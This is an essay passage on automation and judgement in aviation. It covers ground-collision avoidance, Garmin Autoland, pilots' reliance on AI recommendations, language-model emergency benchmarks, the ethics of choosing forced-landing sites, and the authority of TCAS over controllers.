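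Its designers ranked its goals as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions is the system's whole purpose, but it comes last because an unexpected pull-up can itself be dangerous, for example if another fighter is close above. F-16 pilots also often have good reason to fly near the ground, and if unnecessary interruptions led them to switch the system off, it would save fewer lives.

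In an invented example, a cautious version prevents 98 per cent of crashes when switched on, but it pulls up so often that pilots leave it off half the time. If crashes are equally likely whether it is on or off, it prevents 49 per cent of them overall. A version that waits longer prevents only 90 per cent when switched on, but if pilots leave it on 95 per cent of the time, it prevents about 86 per cent overall.

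The US Air Force began using Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2014. Hobbs and Li report that by 2023 it had been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. They also summarise earlier research on pilots' trust in ground-collision systems, in which one pilot thought that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off. Other research found that operators thought better of a system once they had seen it behave as its designers had explained.

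This trust is partly well founded, because pilots notice every unnecessary pull-up. Even after years without interference, they have much less evidence about whether the system would act in time, because most will never come close enough to the ground for it to act. The record of pilots it has saved is better evidence of that.

Auto GCAS has very little to judge when it acts because its designers made the judgements beforehand, when they ranked its goals and chose when it would step in. They made it wait until the pilot had no good reason to continue, when one simple manoeuvre is nearly always right. The system can therefore make acceptable decisions without having judgement, and pilots can use their own judgement until the last moment.

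### An aircraft that chooses its own airport

The other system, Garmin's Autoland, is designed for a more open problem: landing a small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* describes how Autoland takes full control, selects an airport, tells air traffic control what it is doing, and lands. It compares the airports within reach on factors such as weather, terrain, fuel and runway length.

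Garmin Autoland's first use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, flying over Colorado. The aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had added Autoland in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet and the system activated itself. It landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

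Both pilots were conscious, contrary to AVweb's initial report that the pilot had been incapacitated. They had no passengers, and the FAA said they had lost contact with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged. According to Flying, the complex flying conditions were their reason for monitoring the system instead of disconnecting it.

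The landing is good evidence that Autoland can fly an aircraft to a runway in a real emergency. It is much weaker evidence that the system chooses airports well, because Rocky Mountain Metropolitan was the flight's original destination, according to heise online. The pilots also had to decide whether to rely on the machine. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that the aircraft's operator thanked them for their "exceptional judgment".

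Whether Autoland exercises judgement depends on how strictly one defines the word. If several airports are within all the limits and the system picks a good one, it has made a good decision that the limits alone didn't settle. But it can weigh only the factors its designers gave it. A captain might remember that an airport is hosting an air show, or hear on the radio that a runway has just flooded, and a system can't allow for such facts if it has no way of taking them in.

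Whether Autoland's choice of airport is acceptable could depend on whether anyone else aboard can fly. If the only pilot has collapsed, landing at an adequate airport is far better than crashing, so the choice is easy to justify to the passengers. If two capable pilots are aboard, Autoland's choice has to be about as good as the one they would make.

### The argument from personal stake

Some aviation professionals think a machine could never judge acceptably, however many factors it weighed. In EASA's survey, one respondent asked how to teach an AI "the concerns and fears that I may have for my life", so that it would work as hard as a pilot to save everyone aboard. Another wrote that an AI could not fully replace a human co-pilot's intuition.

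1. When the rules run out, an acceptable decision-maker must do everything possible to save the people aboard.
2. Only someone who would die with them can be relied on to do that.
3. Some of what matters in an emergency can't be written down, and only human intuition can detect it.
4. An AI system has no life to lose and no intuition.
5. Therefore, an AI system cannot judge acceptably.

Either the second or the third premise would be enough to support the conclusion. The survey doesn't show how many professionals believe them, because EASA asked for comments only from people who had rejected the automatic go-around. Even they raised other worries more often. Of the 330 separate points EASA identified in the comments, 49 were requests for human oversight, 35 concerned accountability, and 10 were claims that landing involves more than the criteria for a go-around.

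The second premise is appealing because it gives passengers a reason for confidence that takes no expertise to understand. They can't assess a captain's skill, but they know the captain wants to get home too. The engineers who wrote an autonomous system's software would lose money or their reputation in a crash, but not their lives.

However, the premise would also rule out air traffic controllers. The controller who turns the Dallas flight over Tennessee is safe on the ground, and so is the remote pilot of a cargo aircraft. People rely on controllers because of their training, record and professional conscience. If controllers don't need to share the danger, then not sharing it can't be enough to disqualify a machine.

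Danger can also make people's decisions worse. Sullenberger told investigators that his intense focus on the flight path had narrowed his attention. He believed he had kept a safe speed, but the flight recorder showed that during the last 200 feet the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below his intended minimum. The NTSB attributed his difficulty maintaining speed partly to stress and workload. The flight computers, which had nothing at stake, limited how far his commands could raise the nose and so helped prevent a stall.

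Sullenberger's decision shows how valuable intuition can be. He glanced at the landmarks, his height and his speed, and quickly concluded that he couldn't get back. But intuition can also be wrong. An airline pilot in a study by Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), *Beyond Recommendations*, said that pilots have to go with their gut feeling when time is short, and that these decisions are "often not the best". Researchers can test whether experience makes intuition reliable by checking how often intuitive decisions turn out to be sound, and they can check a machine's decisions in the same way.

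More generally, a decision is acceptable because of its reasons and likely results, whatever the motive behind it. Suppose two aircraft lose all engine power in identical conditions. A frightened captain lands one in the river because it is too low to reach a runway, and an autonomous system lands the other there for the same reason. Passengers on both flights are owed the same explanation, and the captain's fear adds nothing to it. A captain who was desperate to live but headed for a runway plainly out of reach would still have made a bad decision.

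A defender of personal stake can accept this and still say that motives matter as evidence. A double engine failure at 3,000 feet is so rare that no system will have much of a record of handling it, so passengers must rely on something else to predict what a decision-maker will do. Someone who wants to live has a strong reason to keep looking for options after the obvious ones run out, while a planner may stop at the end of its list. This is the best version of the argument, but it no longer shows that machines can't judge acceptably. It predicts that people will notice important considerations that a machine's designers left out, and researchers can test that prediction.

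### When pilots follow a recommendation

Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this with 32 professional airline pilots in an A320 simulator. Each pilot had to choose a diversion airport in three emergencies, using one of four versions of a tablet display. The first and simplest had no AI and listed the nearby airports with their weather, runways and other details. The second recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third gave continuous hints, highlighting possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, but made no recommendations. The fourth combined the hints with the recommendations.

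The software was a hand-tuned formula, not a learned model. It scored each airport on many criteria and added up the weighted results, much as the planner for Flight 1549 did. The researchers told the pilots that it considered only the information shown on the display.

In the first two emergencies, the software made little difference to the pilots' choices. After an engine failure near Geneva, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, 31 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI. Fourteen pilots said they would normally prefer Faro, in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Giving up a reasonable general preference when the circumstances changed is a good example of judgement.

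In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg, and the software's top recommendation was Hanover, which had good onward connections for the passengers. But the software didn't consider traffic, and many other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill it up, as had happened in the real event behind the exercise. If a pilot asked about traffic, the researchers said that Hanover was running out of space.

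| Version of the display | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the group given recommendations and the group with no AI was statistically significant, and each group was small. Still, the pilots who received recommendations did much worse, although they had plenty of time to think and knew what the software left out. Two of them considered the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and looked for options themselves.

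The hints could also mislead pilots. The display marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Many pilots considered this harmless but found the colour hard to ignore, and one said the red made Hanover look better.

These results partly support the defender of personal stake. Working without AI, seven of the eight pilots avoided the trap, while an autonomous system using the same formula would have flown to Hanover every time. But none of the pilots was in real danger, so fear for their lives can't explain why they did better. Knowledge of how airports work is a more likely explanation, but only five of the seven gave the traffic as a reason for avoiding Hanover. The other two preferred Berlin for other reasons. Once designers know that traffic matters, they can also give a machine traffic data, and the machine will then check the traffic on every flight.

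The study also suggests that keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee that the decision benefits from that person's judgement. One participant compared the problem to what happens when a captain announces a preferred airport before asking the first officer's opinion. The first officer is then likely to agree, and the captain loses the chance to have a mistake pointed out. Some pilots suggested that the software should show its recommendations only after they had reached their own decision.

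Waiting has a disadvantage, because AI support can save time. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those without AI, though the smallest of these differences was less certain. During the medical emergency, pilots with both hints and recommendations were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference was also somewhat uncertain. Many of them had already picked out Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

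The pilots disagreed about how much judgement they wanted from the software. One wanted it to handle facts such as wind and fuel and leave "soft factors", such as the company's preferences, to the crew. Another wanted it to recognise when an emergency was serious enough to justify landing somewhere "even if I am now busting a limit", a decision that the law leaves to the captain.

### Language models and emergency procedures

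Language models can draw on far more information than a fixed formula, so they might account for factors such as the traffic at Hanover. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to a flight simulator. The system combines live flight data and weather with passages from the aircraft's manuals and aviation regulations, then advises the pilot. It shows that a model can receive the information it would need, but good advice also depends on how the model uses that information.

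*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested models with 300 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as regulations and airport ground operations. The best model scored 82.7 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for a small group of aviation professionals who took a quiz at a conference. The professionals' score is only a rough guide. Knowing the rules is a start, but neither score measures how anyone would act in an emergency.

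*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) tested action more directly. It gave 12 language models 73 emergencies in simulated versions of two light aircraft, including engine failures, fires and landing gear that would not extend. The scenarios assumed that a pilot was flying while the model read the instruments and operated switches and other controls. To succeed, the model had to reach every required final setting without breaking any safety rule. The researchers based these requirements on the aircraft's handbooks but didn't give the models the emergency procedures.

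Each model attempted every task three times. The best, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6 per cent of its attempts, and the weakest in 12.3 per cent. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded all three times on only 39 of the 73 tasks. In two-thirds of all failures, the model achieved the most important results, such as restarting the engine, but left something else undone. These figures probably understate what a real assistant could do, because it would presumably have the handbook and newer models may do better.

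Many of the failures bear on judgement because they were deliberate. The researchers examined 557 failed attempts by four models and found that in 39 per cent, the model had given a reason for departing from the handbook. For example, one model left the standby battery off while restoring electrical power after a fire, because the fire procedure had included switching it off. This was wrong for that aircraft, although the reason sounds sensible.

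Different models also made the same mistakes for similar reasons. These shared errors were concentrated in four types of emergency, which accounted for 20 of the tasks. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts at those tasks, and in 80 per cent of its attempts at 20 others that were about equally hard for weaker models. This suggests that checking one language model with another might not help much, because both could rely on the same faulty reasoning.

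Yuan and colleagues could not test whether a model would depart from a procedure when it should, because the handbook was always right in their tasks. The crew of Flight 1549, by contrast, had a checklist written for a much higher altitude. A test of judgement would need emergencies like theirs, mixed with others in which the procedure looks wrong but is right. Experienced pilots could then assess the model's choices and reasons without knowing whether they came from a person or a machine.

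## Choices about who is put at risk

Sullenberger landed on the Hudson instead of turning back over the city, which kept most of the risk to the people aboard his aircraft. Most aircraft in trouble have no river nearby, and whoever chooses the landing site may also determine who dies.

Suppose an autonomous air taxi with four people aboard loses power and can reach only two landing sites. In a rough, empty field, each occupant would have a 10 per cent risk of death. On a straight road, their risk would be 2 per cent each, but five people on the ground would each face a 5 per cent risk. Multiplying the number of people in each group by their risk and adding the results gives the expected deaths for each site, which is the average number of deaths per landing if the same landing were repeated many times.

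| Landing site | Expected deaths aboard | Expected deaths on the ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 4 × 0.10 = 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Road | 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 | 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.33 |

A system that minimised deaths would land on the road, while one that spared people who never chose to fly would land in the field. Better sensors might end this disagreement, but only if the numbers in the table are wrong. If there were actually seven people on the road, for example, the road's total would be 0.43, and both systems would land in the field.

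### Least harm or bystanders first

The case for minimising total harm is that every life counts equally. If this emergency happened 100 times, landing in the field would kill about 40 people and landing on the road about 33. Suppose the nine people had to agree on a policy without knowing which of them would be aboard. Each would face an average risk of death of 4.4 per cent with the field and 3.7 per cent with the road, so they would all have reason to choose the road.

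Real people have a fair idea of whether they will be in an air taxi or under one. Someone who can't afford air taxis may spend years under their flight paths without ever riding in one. If the aircraft lands on the road, three-quarters of the expected deaths are among people who did not benefit from the flight.

A defender of least harm can answer this without adding up risks. Choosing the field raises each occupant's risk by 8 percentage points, while choosing the road raises each bystander's by 5, so each occupant has more to lose than each bystander. This is a good reply if only the size of the risk matters, but it doesn't address consent.

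The best reason for putting bystanders first is that the people on the road have not consented to any risk from the flight, whereas the passengers chose to fly. Landing on the road would endanger those people to protect the passengers, while landing in the field would leave them as safe as if the aircraft had never taken off.

The passengers could reply that they accepted the ordinary risks of flying, not a policy that always puts bystanders first, and a child aboard may not have accepted even those risks. Absolute priority for bystanders also has absurd results, such as sending four people to near-certain death in a quarry to spare one person on the road a one-in-a-million risk.

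A more plausible version gives extra weight to deaths on the ground. If each counts w times as much as a death aboard, the road scores 0.08 + 0.25w and the field still scores 0.40. The two scores are equal when w is 1.28. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, since the field is the better choice for anyone who thinks a bystander's death is even 30 per cent worse than a passenger's.

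People sometimes care more about who is in danger than about how many. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, ran eight experiments with 3,752 participants. In the original story, two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and a human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the pair or the fisherman. According to the University of Helsinki's *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, people generally thought it better to save the one innocent person, whether the rescuer was a human or a robot. They preferred saving the larger number only when everyone was equally to blame or equally innocent.

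These experiments give little support to putting bystanders first. Air taxi passengers haven't caused the engine failure, so the closer match is the version in which everyone is innocent, and in that version people preferred to save more lives. However, the experiments varied who was at fault, not who had agreed to take a risk.

### Passengers' claims and published rules

An airline or its captain could argue that their first duty is to the people aboard. Passengers have handed over all control of their safety, and the airline has taken charge of them in a way it hasn't for people on the road. On this view, landing on the road is clearly better because it cuts the expected deaths aboard from 0.40 to 0.08.

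But a duty to protect some people doesn't usually include a right to move the danger onto others. A bus driver whose brakes fail isn't entitled to steer into a crowd to give the passengers a softer stop. A system that considered only its passengers would land on the road even if 50 people were standing there. A defender of putting passengers first can avoid this by setting a limit, so that the system does the best it can for its passengers without exposing any bystander to more than, say, a 1 per cent risk. That limit would rule out the road, and most of the moral argument would then be about where to set it.

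There is also a commercial argument that nobody will board an aircraft that might sacrifice them. The evidence from cars is less clear. Sundvall and colleagues cite a worldwide survey in which people preferred self-driving cars to save the most lives, even at the passengers' expense. But people may not want the same thing from the car they are riding in as they want from cars in general.

A fourth approach is to fix a rule and publish it before anyone boards. Manufacturers compete for passengers' business, so a secret rule could easily come to favour passengers over bystanders. Publishing the rule would let residents object to it and let investigators check after an accident whether the system had followed it. The rule might be to choose the landing site with the lowest total, counting each death on the ground as 1.5 deaths aboard. The road would then score 0.455, and the air taxi would land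 in the field.

Emergencies often don't fit rules written in advance, as the crew of Flight 1549 found with their checklist. A rule about how to weigh risks is less vulnerable to this problem than a rule about where to land, because it applies equally to a river, a road or a golf course. The more serious problem is that publishing an unfair rule doesn't make it fair. If a manufacturer announced that its aircraft would always come down in the poorer suburb, the residents would still have grounds for complaint. Publication is better treated as an addition to one of the other principles than as an alternative to them.

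### Programming a ranking and checking it

Engineers can already prove that a program follows a ranking of harms. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues did this in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), using an uncrewed aircraft as their case study. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) explains that in an emergency, planning software proposes several plans, each labelled with the ethical principles it would violate. A second program compares the labels with a ranking of the principles and chooses the plan with the fewest and least serious violations.

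Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an emergency landing in which four principles apply. Harming people is the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

| Possible landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
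| Field containing people | Do not harm people |

The researchers used model checking, in which software works through every possible run of a model of the program, rather than only some of them as in an ordinary test. Four plans can be available in 15 combinations, excluding the case where none is available. The researchers checked the aircraft's choice for each combination and confirmed, for instance, that it would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable.

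This method can't yet decide where the air taxi should land. The case study assumed nobody was aboard, but both of the air taxi's options would violate "do not harm people", so they tie in the ranking. Designers could split the principle in two and rank bystanders above passengers. But because the labels don't include probabilities, the program would then give bystanders absolute priority and choose the quarry. Dennis and Fisher acknowledged in 2018 that researchers didn't know to what extent such labels should record the severity and uncertainty of a harm.

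A program that calculated a weighted total could include probabilities, and proving that it always picked the lower total should be fairly easy. But the proof would not show that the inputs were correct. Dennis and colleagues claim only that their program chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner labels a field as empty when a family is having a picnic behind the hedge, the program can land the aircraft on them without contradicting the proof. Flying describes a similar example from Fisher, in which an aircraft chooses an empty road over a car park beside a school, and notes that a school bus might suddenly appear on the road.

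The proof also covers only the plans that the planner proposes. Atkins's planner proposed only runway landings, so even a verified ranking of its plans would not have included landing on the Hudson.

Finally, the ranking may be wrong, and people who read it can miss the error. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher gave the example of a smart home that had to evacuate its occupants from a fire in the dark. It followed the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology that permits a good act with a bad side effect but forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers scored having the lights on as −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe as +10. The occupants needed the lights to find their way out, so the evacuation used a small harm to achieve a large benefit, and the program ruled it out. Each rule had looked reasonable, and the developers discovered the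 problem by checking a specific scenario. At first they couldn't agree on how to fix it.

*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA, is more pessimistic. It argues that real situations have too many variables for hand-written rules, and asks how many people would have to die before a learning system worked out what not to do. Training the system in a simulator would avoid those deaths. The number of variables is a serious problem for the labels, but less so for the ranking, which can stay short however complicated the world is. Later research has begun to allow for changing surroundings and several interacting systems. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites such work by Ghosh and Smith, which uses a drone as its case study.

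### How people judge a machine that makes the choice

People might not accept even a well-chosen ranking if they held machines to different standards from pilots. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Magar and Scheutz tested whether they do, using three surveys about a military dilemma. A missile strike on a terrorist compound would risk a child's life, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. Participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system facing this choice.

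Of those asked, 72 per cent were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI system and 51 per cent about the autonomous drone. These participants held the machines to the same standard as others held the pilot, and more than 80 per cent said the decision-maker should launch the strike. However, Sundvall and colleagues report that participants blamed the pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while they blamed the AI equally for either. They also blamed the AI less than the pilot for cancelling. Malle, Magar and Scheutz linked this to the chain of command, because a pilot who cancels disobeys superiors.

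That explanation is a good reason not to apply the blame results to civil flight. Nobody orders a captain to land on the road, and US law makes the captain the final authority. A strike is meant to kill, whereas a forced landing is meant to save people, including the airline's own passengers. The drone pilot could cancel the strike, but an aircraft without power has to come down somewhere. The agreement about what the decision-maker should do may apply better to civil flight, although it leaves out everyone who was unwilling to judge a machine.

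Later studies of other dilemmas have mostly found the same agreement. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, report that Malle and colleagues found similar standards for humans and robots across thirteen studies of trolley-style dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The main difference was that people blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found parallel patterns of blame in Japan and the United States. The lower blame for humans who did nothing is almost the reverse of the military result, in which the AI received less blame for holding back.

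The results also vary when the choice isn't about whether to act. Sundvall and colleagues found that people condemned the robot lifeguard more than the human one for saving the two drunken motorboaters. But *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found in three studies with 628 participants that blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether it was a person or a machine. The cases included automated driving, medicine and military decisions. People don't consistently blame machines more, so one can't simply add extra blame for a machine when forecasting how the public would react to a crash.

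People can approve of a machine's choice without wanting a machine to make it. Bigman and Gray's *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* found in nine studies that people disliked machines making moral decisions about driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well.

Chen and Xie also tested something closer to a rule written in advance. They asked 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners, who would all die unless someone diverted it towards a fifth miner. Each participant judged one of four decision-makers.

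| Who the participants judged | Permissible to divert, or to program the robot to | Should do so |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot much alike, but were stricter when the story mentioned the robot's programmers. The comparison between the repairman and the engineers is the most relevant to replacing a captain with software. Those differences were about 8 percentage points and only borderline significant, so they need to be replicated. The story also made the deaths certain, and people may feel differently about a 5 per cent risk.

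Chen and Xie suggest that participants may have objected to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy. If so, publishing a rule for forced landings could make people like the system less, because it would draw attention to the people who wrote the rule. But *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a study in which 302 participants preferred AI more for upholding moral rules than for making moral decisions, with average scores of 46.9 and 34.5, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. More of those considering AI in the rule-upholding role mentioned that it has no ulterior motives. A published rule might therefore be easier to accept if people saw the aircraft as following it and somebody else as responsible for it.

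Neither effect is a reason to keep the rule secret, since residents who object after learning how an aircraft will treat them are better informed than those who don't object because they were never told.

### Rare emergencies and routine routes

Luuk van Dijk thinks these dilemmas get too much attention. He founded Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight control systems for air taxis, and argues in Flying that designers shouldn't build a system that has to choose whom to kill whenever it lands, and that even human pilots rarely get to weigh two bad options calmly. Cars are more likely to face such choices because they have less room to turn away. An autonomous aircraft can avoid whatever it sees and keep an emergency plan ready.

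Few aircraft will probably ever face exactly four people aboard, five on a road and one empty field. A manufacturer with limited time would save more lives by making the engine more reliable than by perfecting the choice between the field and the road. But route-planning systems make a similar trade-off on ordinary days.

Suppose, with invented figures, that air taxis make a million trips a year past a town, each with four people aboard. They crash once per million flight hours, killing all four. Flying over the town takes six minutes, and a crash there also kills an average of one person on the ground. Flying around it over empty farmland takes nine minutes.

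| Route | Expected deaths aboard per year | Expected deaths on the ground per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the town | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Round the town | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

As with the forced landing, the option with fewer deaths puts bystanders in danger. The risk on each trip is tiny, but the software makes the choice a million times a year. The two routes would come out equal only if a death on the ground counted twice as much as a death aboard. With a weight of 1.5, the software would send air taxis over the town, even though it would send one making a forced landing to the field. People who feel strongly about one case can therefore use the other to test whether they really want the weight they chose.

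One argument for treating small risks as morally different is that people accept them when they share the benefits. Most people accept that drivers endanger pedestrians every day because they benefit from traffic themselves. This argument applies reasonably well to a town whose residents all use air taxis, but less well to someone who lives under the busiest route and never flies. Route planners, unlike a crew with only minutes to decide, have time to ask that person first.

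Van Dijk's advice to plan ahead is good, but the choice still has to be made, only earlier. An aircraft that always has a landing site ready has already chosen between the field and the road, perhaps several times a minute. Designers could go further and require routes that keep an empty field within gliding distance, so that the aircraft would seldom need the road. Those routes would often be longer, and the extra minutes in the air would put passengers at slightly higher risk in order to protect people on the ground.

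## Authority, accountability and legitimacy

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision, as distinct from the ability to make it well. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the decision-maker has that right. For example, an engineer who counts a death on the ground as 1.5 deaths aboard has made a decision on behalf of everyone who lives under the route. The residents might think 1.5 is sensible and still question the engineer's right to choose it.

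Suppose a retired controller with a radio sees on a flight-tracking website that the flights to Dulles and Detroit are converging over Tennessee, and tells one crew to turn ten degrees left, the same turn the controller on duty would have chosen. The instruction has perceived legitimacy, but no actual legitimacy, while the crew think it came from air traffic control. Once they learn who sent it, it has neither, although the turn is still correct. An autonomous system would be in the same position if a software update let it issue turn instructions without authorisation.

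### The argument from performance

If people are safer when they follow a machine's instructions, that might seem reason enough to obey it. The philosopher Joseph Raz developed a more precise version of this idea, the normal justification thesis, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would act better on reasons they already have by following the first person's directives than by deciding for themselves. Raz was writing about people and governments, but one can apply his thesis to a machine that tells crews how to avoid each other.

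1. Crews already have a strong reason to avoid other aircraft.
2. A decision-maker has authority over people in some matter if they would act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by deciding for themselves, unless it is more important that they decide for themselves than that they decide well.
3. Crews who follow the system avoid other aircraft more reliably than crews who decide for themselves.
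4. In an imminent collision, deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself.
5. Therefore, the system has authority over crews in an imminent collision.

Few people would dispute the fourth premise. Hardly anyone wants to decide for themselves whether an aircraft should climb or descend if a computer would decide better, though someone may reasonably want to choose their own spouse even if a computer would choose better.

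Raz also held that a directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, not be added as one more reason. An invented example shows why. A system picks the right direction in 99 of 100 encounters, a pilot picks it in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 11 of 100 encounters, and the system will be right in 11 of every 12 disagreements. A pilot who follows the system only when they agree with it will still be wrong in ten of 100 encounters, so they gain nothing from it.

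The second premise is the most doubtful. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that a financial expert isn't entitled to give someone orders, even if that person might do well to follow all the expert's advice. Likewise, the retired controller may be better than the one on duty but has no right to direct the flight. On this view, good performance is a reason to follow a machine's advice, but it doesn't give the machine a right to decide. For that, someone entitled to grant the authority must have granted it, the people affected must have some way to contest how the machine uses it, and someone must answer for the results.

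A defender of the performance argument can reply that the retired controller fails Raz's test. The crew can't check who is speaking, and every other crew nearby is following the controller on duty, so obeying a second voice would make a collision more likely. Authorisation would then matter because it helps people perform better. This is a good reply for the turn over Tennessee, but it doesn't extend to the engineer who chose the weight of 1.5, because passengers and residents have different reasons, and a weight that serves one group better may serve the other worse.

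### An order that outranks the controller

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, already issues orders that take priority over a controller's. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates when each will be closest. After a first alert, it issues its order, officially called a resolution advisory, about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, depending on altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

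At Überlingen, the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend, and seven seconds later TCAS ordered them to climb. According to the German investigators' 2004 report, the co-pilot said TCAS was telling them to climb, and another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. They evidently thought the controller was entitled to decide. The investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so this belief was understandable. The controller had no display of TCAS orders and didn't know he was contradicting one.

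Since ICAO tightened its rules in November 2003, pilots have had to follow a TCAS order even if a controller has told them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is responding to an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. Until the encounter is over, the controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from the others involved. The rules therefore transfer responsibility along with authority, which few proposals for AI do as clearly.

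TCAS passes Raz's test unusually well. Both crews want the same thing, neither can tell what the other is about to do, and a spoken instruction takes several seconds that they may not have. The exception for danger also fits his theory. Raz distinguished large mistakes from clear ones, and thought people could disregard a clear mistake without reopening the whole question. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can tell that a descent is wrong without working out where the other aircraft will be, but a pilot who thinks climbing would be slightly better would have to work that out to know.

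TCAS's order to climb was just as good in July 2002 as it would have been after the rule changed. But obeying TCAS protects a crew only if the other crew doesn't do the opposite, and a rule that everyone knows makes it more likely that both crews will follow TCAS. Überlingen therefore partly supports both sides. Authorisation was essential, but the best explanation is that it would have helped both crews avoid a collision.

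Formal authority doesn't guarantee that people obey. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), by James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reports that in recorded encounters only 13 per cent of pilots responded to orders as promptly and firmly as TCAS assumes. Another 63 per cent moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and 24 per cent moved in the opposite direction. If each of two crews independently had a 24 per cent chance of moving in the opposite direction, at least one would do so in 42 per cent of encounters.

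The danger was probably much smaller than this suggests. Kuchar and Drumm believed that some of these pilots had seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to follow the order. The pilots may often have been right about the aircraft they could see, although a pilot can easily look at the wrong one. The figures are also almost 20 years old. Since 2009, some Airbus aircraft have been able to follow the order automatically, while still letting the pilots take over, which should make late and gentle responses less common.

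### Five conditions for delegating a decision

In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong proposes five conditions for giving AI authority in flight. In Yi's example, a thunderstorm blocks the route of an autonomous air taxi over a city, communications are deteriorating, and another aircraft enters the same corridor. The onboard AI, a remote operator or air traffic control might each claim the decision. Yi's conditions can be used to compare this case with TCAS, though they are not existing international rules.

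| Condition | What it requires | TCAS | The air taxi's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Legal and operational permission to make this decision | ICAO's rule gives its order priority | Someone must first settle whether the AI, the operator or the controller decides |
| Assurance | Evidence that it performs well within defined limits | Engineers can test one narrow task in millions of simulated encounters | Tests must cover storms, traffic, failing links and combinations of them |
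| Auditability | A way to reconstruct the decision, its inputs and any handover | Investigators can replay the recorded encounter through the same logic | The system must also record the alternatives and why it rejected them |
| Adaptability | A check that the permission still holds when conditions change | It gives no orders to descend close to the ground | The permission may lapse just when the radio link fails and nobody else can take over |
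| Answerability | A person or organisation able to explain, correct and respond | Manufacturers, airlines and regulators have established duties | Several organisations shaped the decision, and each may point to another |

TCAS did not meet all of these conditions in 2002. Its authority was unclear, and its logic adapted poorly to the encounter. It kept instructing the 757 to descend, and even to descend faster, while the Tupolev was also descending. Engineers later revised the logic to reverse an instruction more readily in such a case. They could do this because investigators had reconstructed the encounter and somebody was responsible for correcting the design.

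People also contest TCAS orders afterwards. Nobody can appeal one within 35 seconds, but pilots can report a bad order and regulators can change the logic or the rule. Yi would similarly allow an AI to act alone in an emergency, with people reviewing the decision later. Other decisions might need a person's confirmation first, and some could be fully automatic.

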